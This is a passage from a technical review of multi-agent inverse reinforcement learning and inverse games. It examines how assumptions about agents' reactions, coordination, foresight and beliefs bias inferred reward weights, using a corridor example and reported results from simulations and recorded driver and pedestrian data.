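The game also limits which reaction rules are possible. With the man's cost from the corridor example, his reaction slope must lie between −1 and 0 for any positive clearance weight, so a slope of +1.11 would suggest something is wrong. A two-step method ignores this limit unless the observer adds it. Bajari and colleagues describe a variant by Aguirregabiria and Mira that uses more of the game's structure. It calculates new choice probabilities from the estimated parameters, uses them to estimate the parameters again, and repeats.

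### One planner for everyone

Instead of estimating the man's rule, the observer can suppose that one mind chose both people's steps. Muench and colleagues attribute this assumption to Kretzschmar and colleagues (2016), who worked on robots that move among people, and to Pfeiffer and colleagues (2016). It implies that the agents communicate instantly, coordinate perfectly and share the same reward. The maximum-entropy model then gives one probability for both agents' actions:

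P(u₁, u₂) = exp r(u₁, u₂) / ∫∫ exp r(ũ₁, ũ₂) dũ₁ dũ₂

Here the integral covers every combination of both people's actions, whereas under replay it covered only the woman's alternatives. The observer can use ordinary CIOC by joining the two lists of actions into one.

In the corridor, a planner who adds up the two people's costs would minimise

a² + b² + (w + v)(10 − a − b)²

The true weights add up to 1.67. With that total, the planner would make each person step 3.85 units and leave a shortfall of 2.31. The real walkers left a shortfall of 4.41, because neither took the other's benefit into account. An observer who assumes that a planner chose the steps would attribute the larger shortfall to a lack of interest in clearance. A least-squares fit gives a total weight of 0.63, less than half the true value.

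The planner's cost function also contains only the sum of the two clearance weights, so it can't show which agent cares more about clearance. Inga and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated truly cooperative players with the ball and beam. The players' true weights on the ball's position were 20 and 1, but the single-planner method gave each player 10.1. The total was nearly right, and the predicted motion was accurate even with noisy measurements. For the beam's angle, even the total was wrong, at 1.2 instead of 11.

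Sometimes one function can describe several agents without a planner. In a potential game, whenever an agent improves its own outcome by changing its action, a shared function, the potential, improves too. If the walkers in the corridor move at the same time, the potential is

a²/w + b²/v + (10 − a − b)²

The potential function is smallest at the equilibrium steps of 3.75 and 2.5, and it contains the two weights separately. *Identification methods for ordinal potential differential games* (Varga, Huang and Hohmann, 2024) proposes two methods for finding such functions in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. According to Peters and colleagues, some earlier multi-agent methods work only for potential games.

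The potential doesn't restore the reaction term in the corridor. If the woman moves first, the function above fits her recorded step perfectly when w = 0.6, because its slope with respect to her step is taken with the man's step held fixed, as in replay.

### What happens when agents coordinate more than the observer assumes

Muench and colleagues tested the planner assumption in a simulation of two agents walking towards the same goal. Both received the reward

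−α₁(x₁² + x₂²) − α₂(u₁² + u₂²) − α₃(u₁ + u₂)²

where x is an agent's position relative to the goal and u is its movement. The three weights cover distance from the goal, effort and interaction. The interaction term penalises the agents unless their movements cancel out. Muench and colleagues generated 2,000 encounters of 14 steps each, first with independent agents and then with a central planner.

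The average paths were nearly identical, but the planner's actions had 1.9 times the variance. Under the planner, if one agent moved too far one way, the other could compensate at the same moment, so large deviations carried a smaller penalty. The correlation between the agents' deviations was −0.7, compared with −0.1 for the independent agents.

Without the distance term, a single step is the same as the earlier one-step game, in which each independent agent's action had a variance of 1/8. Under a planner, each action has a variance of 2/7, about 2.3 times as large, and the agents' actions have a correlation of −0.75.

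Muench and colleagues then inferred the weights with GS-CIOC, which assumes that the agents choose independently. GS-CIOC recovered the true weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0 from the independent agents' data, but returned 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6 from the planner's data. In a maximum-entropy model, more varied behaviour implies smaller weights, so the nearly doubled variance in the planner's data roughly halved all three estimates.

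Assuming too little coordination therefore also biases the weights, but here it mainly changed their overall scale. The inferred ratio of the interaction weight to the effort weight was 3.2 instead of 3, so the agents' relative priorities were nearly right.

Assuming too much coordination can be worse. If the observer fits the planner model to independent agents in the one-step game, it infers an interaction weight of 0 and an effort weight of 4 because the agents' actions are uncorrelated. These are the same errors that replay produced.

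The planner model also can't represent agents who share only some of each other's goals. In another simulation by Muench and colleagues, a pedestrian on a zebra crossing values the car's progress but not the rest of the car's reward, and speeds up at first to let the car through sooner. A single planner would make the pedestrian share all of the car's goals.

Muench and colleagues recommend the planner model when a central controller directs the agents, as it might in a fleet of warehouse robots. For people, the correlation between their deviations can help indicate whether the model fits, but a slow camera can make it misleading. If the camera records one frame per second and the man reacts within half a second, the two people will seem to have moved together even though he was only responding to her.

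## How large the error is in experiments

Researchers can measure the bias directly only if they know the true reward weights, so they simulate agents with weights they have chosen and check how closely each method recovers those weights from the agents' behaviour. With recordings of real people, they can only test how well the inferred weights predict what people do, which is weaker evidence.

### Two walkers with known weights

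Muench and colleagues report the simplest test in their supplement. It reuses the two simulated walkers from their comparison with a central planner. The walkers head for the same goal and receive a penalty unless their movements cancel out, but in this version they choose independently and have different weights. Muench and colleagues simulated 2,000 encounters, fitted CIOC to each walker while replaying the other's path, and repeated the procedure with three sets of random numbers.

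| Walker | Feature | True weight | CIOC's weight | CIOC's weight ÷ true weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance from goal | 0.40 | 0.245–0.248 | 0.61–0.62 |
| 1 | Effort | 1.50 | 1.017–1.043 | 0.68–0.70 |
| 1 | Interaction | 2.50 | 1.945–1.954 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Distance from goal | 0.20 | 0.122–0.123 | 0.61–0.62 |
| 2 | Effort | 1.00 | 0.712–0.723 | 0.71–0.72 |
| 2 | Interaction | 3.00 | 2.042–2.060 | 0.68–0.69 |

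Every inferred weight was 22% to 39% too low. The three repetitions differed by less than 3%, so this is bias rather than sampling error. GS-CIOC, which models both walkers' reactions, recovered all six weights correctly to one decimal place.

CIOC distorts a walker's apparent priorities because it does not shrink all the weights by the same factor. A uniform reduction would only have made the walker look less consistent. Dividing walker 1's weights by 0.69 corrects the effort weight, but leaves the goal weight at 0.36 instead of 0.40 and the interaction weight at 2.83 instead of 2.50. Relative to effort, the interaction weight is 14% too high for walker 1 and 5% too low for walker 2, so an observer could not correct the ratio by always adjusting it in the same direction.

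The error also makes the two walkers look more alike than they are. Relative to effort, walker 2 cares 1.8 times as much about the interaction as walker 1 does, but CIOC's weights give a ratio of 1.5.

A rough calculation suggests why the weights shrank. Consider a single step and ignore the goal. With effort weight e and interaction weight k, replay predicts that each walker will offset a fraction k/(e + k) of the other's random deviation. The real walker can't see that deviation coming and offsets none of it, which looks to the observer like extra randomness. The two walkers' actions vary equally in this example, so if the average paths keep the ratio of the weights right, the fit has to multiply both weights by

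1 / (1 + k²/(e + k)²)

This gives 0.72 for walker 1 and 0.64 for walker 2, close to what Muench and colleagues found. Most of the shrinkage therefore probably comes from assuming the walkers had foreknowledge rather than from ignoring their reactions.

The test isolates the obstacle assumption well because the rest of the model was correct. The rewards were quadratic, the dynamics were linear, and the features were the true ones. The test also favours GS-CIOC, because Muench and colleagues used GS-CIOC itself to generate the behaviour.

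### When the error is mild

Neumeyer and colleagues generated their data differently, by dividing positions, speeds and accelerations into a grid and repeatedly updating one agent's policy while holding the other's fixed, until neither policy changed. GS-CIOC works with continuous movements, so the test also involved a slight mismatch between its model and the data.

In Neumeyer and colleagues' first simulation, two agents approach an intersection from different roads. Each has a goal position and is penalised for speed, acceleration and being close to the other agent. The closeness penalty is a smooth bump centred on the crossing point. The researchers fixed every weight except the interaction weight at its true value. They then computed new policies from each method's weights and scored each policy by the log-probability per time step it assigned to held-out behaviour.

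| Weights used | Interaction weight, agents 1 and 2 | Log-probability, agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True | −8.0, −8.0 | −1.581, −1.595 |
| GS-CIOC | −7.1, −7.3 | −1.586, −1.595 |
| CIOC | −6.1, −6.3 | −1.616, −1.611 |
| No interaction | 0, 0 | −1.926, −1.934 |

CIOC's weights are 24% and 21% too small, but the obstacle assumption causes only part of that error. GS-CIOC's weights are also about 10% too small, which Neumeyer and colleagues attribute to the grid and to approximating the bump with a quadratic. Both problems affect CIOC too. CIOC's weights are 14% smaller than GS-CIOC's, which is a better estimate of the error the obstacle assumption causes. In the corridor formula, w(1 + s), a reaction slope of about −0.14 would produce an error of that size.

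The error is small because neither agent gains much by influencing the other. Each has its own goal to reach, and they affect each other only near the crossing point. The experiment also fixed the other weights at their true values, so the error could not spread to them. Neumeyer and colleagues report that CIOC's results are hard to interpret when no weight is fixed.

The error has little effect on the log-probabilities. CIOC's weights achieve 90% of the possible improvement over the model with no interaction for agent 1, and 95% for agent 2. A researcher who saw only the predictions would have little reason to suspect that the interaction weight was almost a quarter too small.

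### When one agent works through another

The same paper contains a much harder case for CIOC. Two agents move along one line. The follower is rewarded for being near the leader, and the leader is rewarded when the follower ends up at a certain position. Neumeyer and colleagues fitted all six weights, first with only quadratic rewards and then with a smooth bump for the follower's attraction to the leader. The signs of the weights depend on how they defined each feature, so only the sizes matter here.

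| What the weight applies to | True | GS-CIOC, quadratic | CIOC, quadratic | GS-CIOC, bump | CIOC, bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's acceleration | 10 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Leader's speed | 10 | 9.7 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| Follower's acceleration | 10 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Follower's speed | 10 | 10.3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| Follower's closeness to leader | −10 | −9.8 | −2.5 | −8.0 | −3.7 |
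| Follower's closeness to leader's chosen position | 25 | 23.9 | 0 | 34.3 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are not really estimates, because CIOC had no gradient for that weight and never adjusted it.

As the bias formula predicts, the error from the missing goal spread to a weight that has nothing to do with the follower. The leader moved only to draw the follower along. If an observer doesn't account for that motive, the best explanation for the movement is that the leader hardly minds moving, which is probably why the leader's speed penalty fell from 10 to 3.4.

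The follower's weights are also wrong, probably for a different reason. Replay assumes that the follower knew where the leader would go. A follower with that knowledge could head straight there, but the simulated one had to wait to see where the leader went. CIOC accounted for the delay with a weak reward for closeness to the leader and a strong penalty on speed. The true weights for closeness and speed are equal in size, but CIOC made the speed weight seven times as large.

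These errors affect predictions. In the quadratic case, CIOC's weights made the agents' held-out actions 39% less probable per time step than the true weights did, compared with 5% at the intersection. GS-CIOC's weights caused no measurable drop. However, inferred weights can fit the actions almost as well as the true weights even when one of them is far off. In the bump case, GS-CIOC overestimated the leader's goal weight by 37%, yet the log-probability under its weights was only 0.01 below that under the true weights.

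In a third simulation, Neumeyer and colleagues reversed the attraction, so that one agent had to push the other towards a position by approaching it. They report the agents' behaviour but not the inferred weights. The pushing agent moved much as it did with the true weights when it used GS-CIOC's weights, but stood still when it used CIOC's.

The agents at the intersection had goals of their own, but an agent that leads or pushes another moves only because of how the other will react, and CIOC leaves that reaction out. Neumeyer and colleagues chose the leading and pushing examples to show where CIOC fails, so the results don't measure how often real pedestrians or drivers behave this way.

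### Trying the weights in new encounters

Mehr and colleagues simulated something more like ordinary traffic, in which two or three agents head for separate goals while trying not to collide. The agents place different weights on staying close to a straight reference path, saving effort and keeping away from the others. The researchers generated 200 trajectories from their noisy equilibrium, then fitted their game method to all the agents together and CIOC to each agent separately, treating the others as obstacles.

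To compare the methods, they put each one's weights into their game solver, simulated 200 encounters from new starting positions, and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each feature's distribution was from the true one. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and d²/2 for two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. The table gives the range over all agents in two test tasks.

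| Feature | Game method, 2 agents | CIOC, 2 agents | Game method, 3 agents | CIOC, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the reference path | 0.03–0.13 | 0.15–1.90 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.08–2.58 |
| Effort | 0.02–0.08 | 0.07–0.17 | 0.02–0.14 | 0.02–0.17 |
| Closeness to others | 0.04–0.06 | 1.09–1.77 | 0.05–0.17 | 0.49–0.94 |

In the two-agent tasks, CIOC's divergences for closeness equal those between bell curves 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations apart, while the game method's correspond to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. CIOC did much better on effort than on closeness. In one of the three-agent tasks, it matched the effort of all three agents more closely than the game method did. For the second agent in that task, CIOC's divergence was 0.04 and the game method's was 0.14.

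The direction of the error is easier to see from the agents' final positions. After six seconds of the two-agent tasks, agents with CIOC's weights were 22% to 47% closer to their goals than agents with the true weights. This would happen if CIOC had underestimated the weight on clearance relative to the weight on reaching the goal, as replay did for the woman in the corridor.

However, the methods differed in more than the obstacle assumption. Mehr and colleagues ran CIOC on shortened sections of the trajectories, and cutting up an encounter can by itself change the inferred weights, as Peters and colleagues found with incomplete recordings.

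The measured error also depends on the use of a game solver for testing. In the corridor, the woman's replayed weight of 0.6 predicts her step exactly if the man's path is fixed, but predicts a much too short step in a game where she expects him to react. A game solver is the right way to test whether weights are correct for agents who react, but the results don't show how well CIOC would have predicted under its own assumption that other agents' paths are fixed.

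In the journal version, Mehr and colleagues also tested the open-loop method of Peters and colleagues, which infers all agents' rewards together but ignores that agents anticipate each other's reactions. The method of Mehr and colleagues came closer to the true distributions than either of the other two, but it had an advantage because the data came from the kind of equilibrium it assumes.

A newer simulation by Liu and colleagues covers larger groups, in which 2, 4 or 20 agents swap positions without colliding. One of the methods compared predicts that the other agents will keep a constant velocity and plans around them. It infers no weights, so the comparison can show error only in the trajectories, not bias in the weights. With two agents, its average error was about the same as the full game method's (0.12 and 0.13). With 4 and 20 agents, its error was about 1.6 times the full game method's.

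Liu and colleagues report errors in the weights for the methods that infer them, including the open-loop method. They measure error as one minus the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, which can't exceed 1 when all the weights are positive. Several of the reported errors are well above 1, and some are above 5, so either the definition or the numbers must be wrong. In the two-agent task, where the reported errors are possible, the average error was 0.12 for the open-loop method and 0.20 for the full method, but each method's standard deviation was larger than its average.

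### Recorded drivers

Mehr and colleagues also applied both methods to their recordings of 87 merges from the same slip road onto a motorway in China. They inferred nine weights each for the joining driver and the driver behind, then simulated each merge ten times from its recorded starting position. For comparison, they fitted the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers follow the car ahead.

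| Average | Recorded | Game method | CIOC | Intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining car's speed (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| Following car's speed (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.57 |
| Distance from joining car to car in front (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 8.04 | 7.95 |
| Distance from joining car to following car (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 7.01 | 6.84 |

The game method came closer than CIOC to both speeds, and its predicted positions over five seconds were clearly more accurate. But CIOC came closer on both distances, including the gap between the joining car and the one behind, where the two drivers have to negotiate. The game method was off by 1.27 metres on that gap and CIOC by 0.44. Mehr and colleagues consider the two methods' distance results similar and suggest that average distance is more uncertain.

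None of these figures measures bias, because nobody knows the drivers' true weights. Accurate prediction doesn't show that inferred weights are correct, since the intelligent driver model has no reward weights and still predicted positions about as accurately as the game method. On the same recordings, the open-loop game method produced jerky paths that Mehr and colleagues call far from realistic and attribute to overfitting. The traffic was also moving at only about 12 kilometres per hour, and drivers may negotiate differently at higher speeds.

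*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides a cleaner comparison because it changes only how the surrounding cars behave and keeps the inference method the same. The surrounding cars either stay on their recorded paths whatever the studied driver does, or brake if that driver gets too close. The recordings cover 100 drivers on US Highway 101 in California, half of whom changed lanes. The researchers divided each driver's journey into 50 five-second scenes, used 35 to learn that driver's weights, and tested them on the other 15. They also learned one shared set of weights from 20 drivers.

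For each scene, the method generates a limited set of possible trajectories and rates how probable each one is. The error is the distance between the driver's actual position after five seconds and the nearest position predicted by the three most probable trajectories.

| Weights | Surrounding cars | Error in training scenes (m) | Error in test scenes (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each driver | React | 1.57 | 2.07 |
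| Separate for each driver | Stay on recorded paths | 1.53 | 2.15 |
| Shared by all drivers | React | 2.23 | 2.68 |
| Shared by all drivers | Stay on recorded paths | 2.16 | 3.17 |

Replay fitted the training scenes slightly better but predicted new scenes worse, by 4% with separate weights and 18% with shared ones. The researchers explain this by looking at the alternatives the driver rejected. For example, a driver might have been able to move into a gap because the car behind would have braked. If replay keeps that car on its recorded path, the same move ends in a crash or a near miss.

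Staying in lane then requires no further explanation. In reality the move was possible, and the driver may have rejected it for comfort or to avoid making someone brake. Replay hides this evidence about the driver's priorities. It also makes the recorded choice look better than it was, which may be why the fit to the training scenes improves.

This mechanism applies to methods that compare very different trajectories. CIOC considers only small departures from the recorded path, and these departures would rarely turn a safe manoeuvre into a crash.

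Other modelling choices mattered more than whether the surrounding cars reacted. The reward included a feature for how hard the driver makes other cars brake. Removing it increased the test error to 2.20 metres with separate weights for each driver and 3.41 metres with shared weights. Both increases were larger than those from replay. Using separate weights instead of shared ones reduced the error by 0.6 metres even when the other cars reacted.

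The prediction error can also change when the weights don't. In another test, the researchers kept each driver's learned weights but forecast the surrounding cars' movements instead of starting from the recordings. The average error rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres, an increase three times the difference in error between reacting cars and replayed ones.

### Recorded pedestrians

The largest reported advantage for game-based inference on recorded crowds comes from Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*. They adapted the method of Mehr and colleagues to pedestrians and compared it with single-agent maximum-entropy inference. Their new Speedway dataset comes from a busy campus crossing. The other datasets are older and widely used to test predictions. Each cell gives the average distance between predicted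 and actual positions, followed by the distance at the end of the path, in metres.

| Dataset | Single-agent method | Game-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Speedway | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.26, 0.60 |
| ETH and UCY, mean of five scenes | 0.52, 1.17 | 0.22, 0.36 |
| SCAND | 0.42, 0.85 | 0.23, 0.67 |

On Speedway, the single-agent errors are only 1.5 and 1.3 times as large by these figures, although Chandra and colleagues describe the result as more than a twofold improvement. The ratios are higher on ETH and UCY, at 2.4 and 3.3, where they consider the crowds sparser, with fewer close interactions. If the single-agent method did worse because it ignored reactions, one would expect the larger gap on Speedway.

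Part of the difference probably arises because the single-agent method uses one reward function for everyone, while the game-based method gives each person separate weights. On Highway 101, separate weights improved predictions considerably without any change in how the other cars behaved. A fair test of the obstacle assumption would give each pedestrian separate weights in both methods.

The Speedway scenes may also contain less interaction than they appear to. After cleaning the data, Chandra and colleagues had 20 paths, five in each of four directions. They built 500 three-person scenes from every combination of these paths that fit one of four patterns, such as two people walking in opposite directions while a third crosses. Unless all 20 people were at the crossing together, many scenes must combine people who never met and so could not have reacted to one another.

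Chandra and colleagues also show that Speedway trajectories have higher entropy, and so are less predictable, than those in two driving datasets. One is INTERACTION, which contains the motorway merges that Mehr and colleagues used. But entropy measures how varied the movements are, and people can move in varied ways without responding to anyone.

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence that the common datasets hardly test interaction. The study measured how much including each neighbour in a scene as an input improved leading models' predictions, averaging over different combinations of the other inputs. It then averaged the largest contribution from each scene over the dataset. The result is zero if no neighbour improves the model's predictions.

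They applied this measure to models that are supposed to account for interactions, including Trajectron++, a neural network for predicting movement. On ETH and UCY, a large set of drone recordings of Stanford's campus, and the driving dataset nuScenes, the models used only the past path of the person or vehicle they were predicting. On recordings of basketball games, the same kinds of model did use the other players' movements, so they could learn about interactions when this helped prediction. *Who Walks With You Matters* (2024) reports a similar contrast for a newer model, where social interactions contribute far more to predictions of basketball players than of pedestrians.

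Chandra and colleagues list an average error of 0.20 metres for Trajectron++ on the five ETH and UCY scenes, slightly lower than the 0.22 metres of their own method. According to Makansi and colleagues, Trajectron++ achieves its accuracy there without using the neighbours, so these results are hard to interpret as evidence about how pedestrians react to each other.

Pedestrians in these recordings may still react to each other. Once someone has begun to swerve, their past path already contains part of the manoeuvre, so a model can predict the rest without data on the person they are avoiding. Makansi and colleagues also point out that interactions are usually rare and brief, but can be crucial when they occur. A method could get the weight people place on clearance wrong and still have a low average error, because most of the test data shows people walking undisturbed.

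## Whether game models bring errors of their own

In most of the simulations where inverse games beat CIOC, the simulated agents played the kind of game that the winning method assumed. But real people may not foresee each other's reactions, may misjudge what the other person wants, or may hardly think ahead. An inverse game has to make assumptions about each of these, so a sceptic can object that it replaces one wrong assumption with several that are harder to check.

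The corridor shows how large such an error could be. Suppose both people move at the same moment, so that replay is exact. The woman steps 3.75 units and the man steps 2.5, leaving a shortfall of 3.75. An observer who wrongly thinks she moved first will assume she foresaw his reaction slope of −0.4 and so expected each unit of her step to gain only 0.6 units of clearance. To explain the size of her step, the observer infers a clearance weight of 1.67, although her true weight is 1.

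In general, if she expects a reaction slope of s and the observer's model has her expecting ŝ, then

recovered weight = w(1 + s)/(1 + ŝ)

Replay sets ŝ to zero. A game model calculates ŝ from the man's weight, which here gives −0.4. Suppose he reacts with that slope, but she foresees only part of his reaction. Her true weight is 1 in every row.

| Slope she expects | Weight from replay | Weight from the game model |
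|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| −0.2 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| −0.3 | 0.70 | 1.17 |
| −0.4 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The two methods are equally wrong at −0.25, so the game model gives the better weight only if she foresees more than five-eighths of his reaction. Simulations can't show how much people foresee, because researchers choose that amount when they generate the data.

### Assuming the wrong kind of play

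In the simulation where one car guides another into a lane, Li and colleagues applied open-loop inference to agents who follow a feedback equilibrium. Their feedback method did better overall in tests with ten recordings at each of ten levels of measurement noise.

Li and colleagues' three error measures are all distances between paths, so they don't measure how far the open-loop weights were from the true values of 0, 8, 4 and 4. The predictions also came from a feedback game, which may have favoured the method that assumes one. Li and colleagues didn't test the opposite mistake, fitting a feedback game to agents who play open-loop. In the corridor, that mistake raised the weight from 1 to 1.67.

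Whether agents use feedback or open-loop play also affects how much a misperception matters. In another of their examples, two agents try to catch each other, but the first acts as if the second's coordinates were twice their true values. Only the feedback paths were robust to this error. An observer who assumed the wrong kind of play could therefore also misjudge how well the agents see each other.

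### How far ahead people look

Most inverse games assume that an agent cares equally about every moment until the end of its plan. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (Armstrong, Park and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is the agent's discount factor, and infers γ along with the agent's other unknown parameters. A γ of 1 gives the usual assumption, while an agent with a γ of 0.5 gives a cost ten steps ahead about a thousandth of its full weight.

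A method that infers the agents' discount factors (γ) was compared with an otherwise identical one that fixes γ at 1. The first test used two simulated, short-sighted delivery robots on a crossing. The second used a drone recording from Aachen in which two pedestrians and two cars share an intersection for about six and a half seconds. On average, inferring the discount factors reduced trajectory error by more than 33%.

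Some of that improvement would be expected anyway, because the extra parameter gives the model more freedom to fit each agent. On the Aachen recording, a sizeable error remained even without added measurement noise. Armstrong and colleagues suggest two main causes. Their cost functions may be too simple, and they assume open-loop play because it is easier to compute, although they consider feedback play closer to how people behave.

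The discount factors can be hard to estimate precisely. With the robots' other parameters fixed at their true values, the fit barely changed as long as the two discount factors were similar and both above about 0.5. The researchers therefore added a small penalty that pulls the estimates towards 1, which amounts to a prior belief that agents are far-sighted.

In the corridor, the observer cannot tell short-sightedness from indifference. If the woman makes the effort now and gets the clearance later, her step equals γw(1 + s) times the shortfall. Suppose the observer finds that γw(1 + s) is 0.6. She may value clearance at 1 and foresee the man's reaction, or value it at 1, foresee nothing and discount it by 40%, or value it at only 0.6. Including γ in the model removes a questionable assumption but gives the observer one more unknown to separate from the weight.

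### Wrong beliefs about one another

In most inverse games, the agents know each other's objectives and only the observer has to infer them. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, call this level-1 inference. In their level-2 version, each agent knows its own objective but has only a guess about everyone else's. It computes the equilibrium of the game it believes it is playing and carries out its own part. The observer looks for the combination of objectives and guesses that best reproduces what all the agents did.

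Suppose again that both people in the corridor move at once, with true weights of 1 for her and 2/3 for him. If she thinks his weight is v̂, her step is

a = 10w/(1 + w + v̂)

If she wrongly believes his weight is 2, she expects him to step 5 units, so she steps only 2.5 herself. He knows her weight and also steps 2.5 because he expects her to do more. The shortfall is 5, twice what she expected.

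Level-1 inference gives both people a weight of 0.5, which explains both steps exactly. This is half of her true weight, and it is also too low for him, even though he was right about her weight. Replay gives the same answer because neither person expected to influence the other, so treating the encounter as a game does not correct the error.

Level-2 inference can represent what really happened but can't identify it from these two steps. Her step of 2.5 fits any combination in which v̂ = 3w − 1. She might have a weight of 1 and think his is 2, or a weight of 2 and think his is 5. Observing the same mistake at different desired clearances wouldn't help, because all the steps would change in proportion to the clearance.

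Khan and colleagues simulated two cars side by side on a two-lane road. Both cars had the same target lane and had to stay at least two metres apart. Each car had an estimate of which part of the road the other was aiming for, and the researchers varied these estimates across 64 simulations. With correct estimates, the second car changed lanes safely. Moderately wrong estimates could still lead to a successful lane change, though sometimes an aggressive one. With very wrong estimates, the cars often got stuck beside each other.

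An observer of a deadlock between two drivers might conclude that both were happy where they were. In a simulation where the deadlock eventually resolved, both kinds of inference initially estimated that the two cars were aiming for the middle of the road. Level-2 inference also wrongly inferred that each driver believed this about the other, and explained the deadlock that way. The search started from the middle of the road, so these early estimates may partly reflect the starting point.

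When the second car began to change lanes, the method quickly inferred what that car actually believed about the first. It also found that the first car had expected the second to prefer the other lane, but it never fully recovered the first car's belief about the second, because that belief stopped affecting the first car's actions once the cars had separated.

The example shows that a misunderstanding can look like a preference, but it provides little evidence about bias in reward weights, because the observer already knew the weights and inferred only the target positions. Level-1 inference had also found both cars' true targets by the end, although it couldn't explain the deadlock.

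For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Khan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the prediction error of the best level-1 fit. The limit rises as the games the agents imagine differ more from the real one. They also derive a lower limit, which they argue is affected by disagreement between the agents' imagined games. But the corridor is a game of this kind, and level-1 inference fits it perfectly despite the disagreement, so any valid lower limit must be zero there, and mistaken beliefs can bias the weights without causing any prediction error.

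### Agents who are still learning

People can correct their beliefs as they watch each other, which creates a further problem. Soltanian and Zhang (2026), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning*, study two agents who each infer the other's objective while they interact. After every action, an agent updates its estimate:

new estimate = old estimate − α(predicted action − actual action) × (change in prediction per unit of estimate)

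where α sets the speed of learning. To predict the other agent's action, it needs to know what the other agent believes about it. The usual shortcut is to assume that the other agent is fully informed. Their method, N-PACE, instead keeps a running estimate of what the other agent has learned so far.

Suppose the man in the corridor thinks the woman's clearance weight is 4, when it is actually 1. He expects her to do most of the stepping aside, so he steps only 1.18 units. If she assumes he knows her true weight, she will infer that his weight is 0.27. If she realises he thinks hers is 4, she will infer the correct value, 0.67.

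Soltanian and Zhang simulated 300 encounters at an intersection, drawing each car's weight on keeping a safe distance at random between 20 and 50.

| What each car does | Collisions | Average crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the other's weight | 0 | 1.50 |
| Assumes the other is fully informed | 13 | 1.59 |
| Uses N-PACE | 4 | 1.60 |
| Uses N-PACE and signals its own weight | 0 | 1.50 |
| Plans for the worst possible weight | 2 | 1.65 |

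N-PACE avoided most of the collisions caused by assuming a fully informed partner, and signalling helped further. A car that signals incurs a small penalty if the other car misjudges its reward weight, so it chooses actions that make the weight easier to infer. Signalling also raised the car's average control effort from 4.86 to 5.44, so an outside observer who didn't know about the signalling might conclude that the car put less weight on effort.

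The researchers also prove that N-PACE's estimates converge in a class of games where each agent's action depends linearly on its own unknown parameter, if the learning rate is small and behaviour varies enough. When each agent assumes that the other is fully informed, one agent's error affects the other's, and the estimates may fail to converge whatever the learning rate.

N-PACE requires knowledge of how the other agent learns and what it initially believed. Soltanian and Zhang simulated a lane merge in which each car misjudged the other's initial belief by up to 70%. N-PACE converged on the true weights and outperformed the usual shortcut in all 50 runs, but it began to diverge with larger errors. Robots built by the same company might have access to each other's learning rules, but someone studying recordings of strangers would have to guess them. Soltanian and Zhang leave inferring a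 person's learning rule to future work.

### When several sets of weights fit equally well

Even an observer with the right model may not be able to find the right weights. For open-loop play, Molloy and colleagues give conditions under which there is only one answer. After fixing one weight at 1, the observer needs as many equations as there are weights left to find, none of them implied by the others. Each equation comes from a moment when the player could have acted slightly differently.

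Their one-player example had two unknown weights. Data from a single moment never determined them, but data from two moments, the start and end of the recording, gave the right answer. However, the equations were barely independent. In the matrix that determines the weights, one direction is more than 10,000 times weaker than the other, so a small measurement error could change the answer greatly.

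The other method also estimates the costates, which measure how much a small change in each part of the state would affect a player's objective. To recover a unique set of weights, any remaining ambiguity must affect only the costates. In the simulated mid-air encounter, many different costates fitted the data, but only one set of weights did.

An observer can check these conditions from a recording without knowing the true weights, but they guarantee only that the answer is unique. Molloy and colleagues prove that the answer is also correct if the players are in an open-loop equilibrium and the model has the right dynamics and features. When the woman in the corridor moves first, replay gives a unique but wrong answer of 0.6.

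Feedback play can also leave the reward weights ambiguous. Li and colleagues describe two players who push the same object towards a target, where the second player's penalty for effort is twice the first's. From any given starting point, the object follows exactly the same path whether both players put a weight of 1 on its distance from the target or the first player's weight is ½ and the second's is 2. Fixing the overall size of the weights doesn't remove this ambiguity.

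The object moves the same way in both cases because the players have swapped roles. Relative to the cost of effort, the first player cares twice as much as the second in one case and half as much in the other. At the last step, the first player provides two-thirds of the push in one case and one-third in the other. An observer could therefore tell the cases apart by measuring each player's push, but not by watching the object alone.

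Measuring everyone's actions isn't always enough either. In *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, Ren and Kamgarpour (2025) describe all the costs consistent with a given feedback equilibrium when dynamics are linear, costs are quadratic and random disturbances follow a bell curve. They assume at first that the observer knows each player's exact rule for responding to every state, which is far more than a recording shows. Working backwards from the last time step, they derive linear equations for each player's costs at each step.

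There are always fewer equations than unknowns. In the three-player example, each player has 13 unknown cost entries at each moment, and the equations supply only four conditions. Many different costs therefore produce the same behaviour, and the algorithm picks one of them. The 2026 work on games with effort-dependent noise reached a similar conclusion for costs that stay constant over time. Assuming a few fixed features reduces the number of unknowns, but the quality of the weights then depends on which features are chosen.

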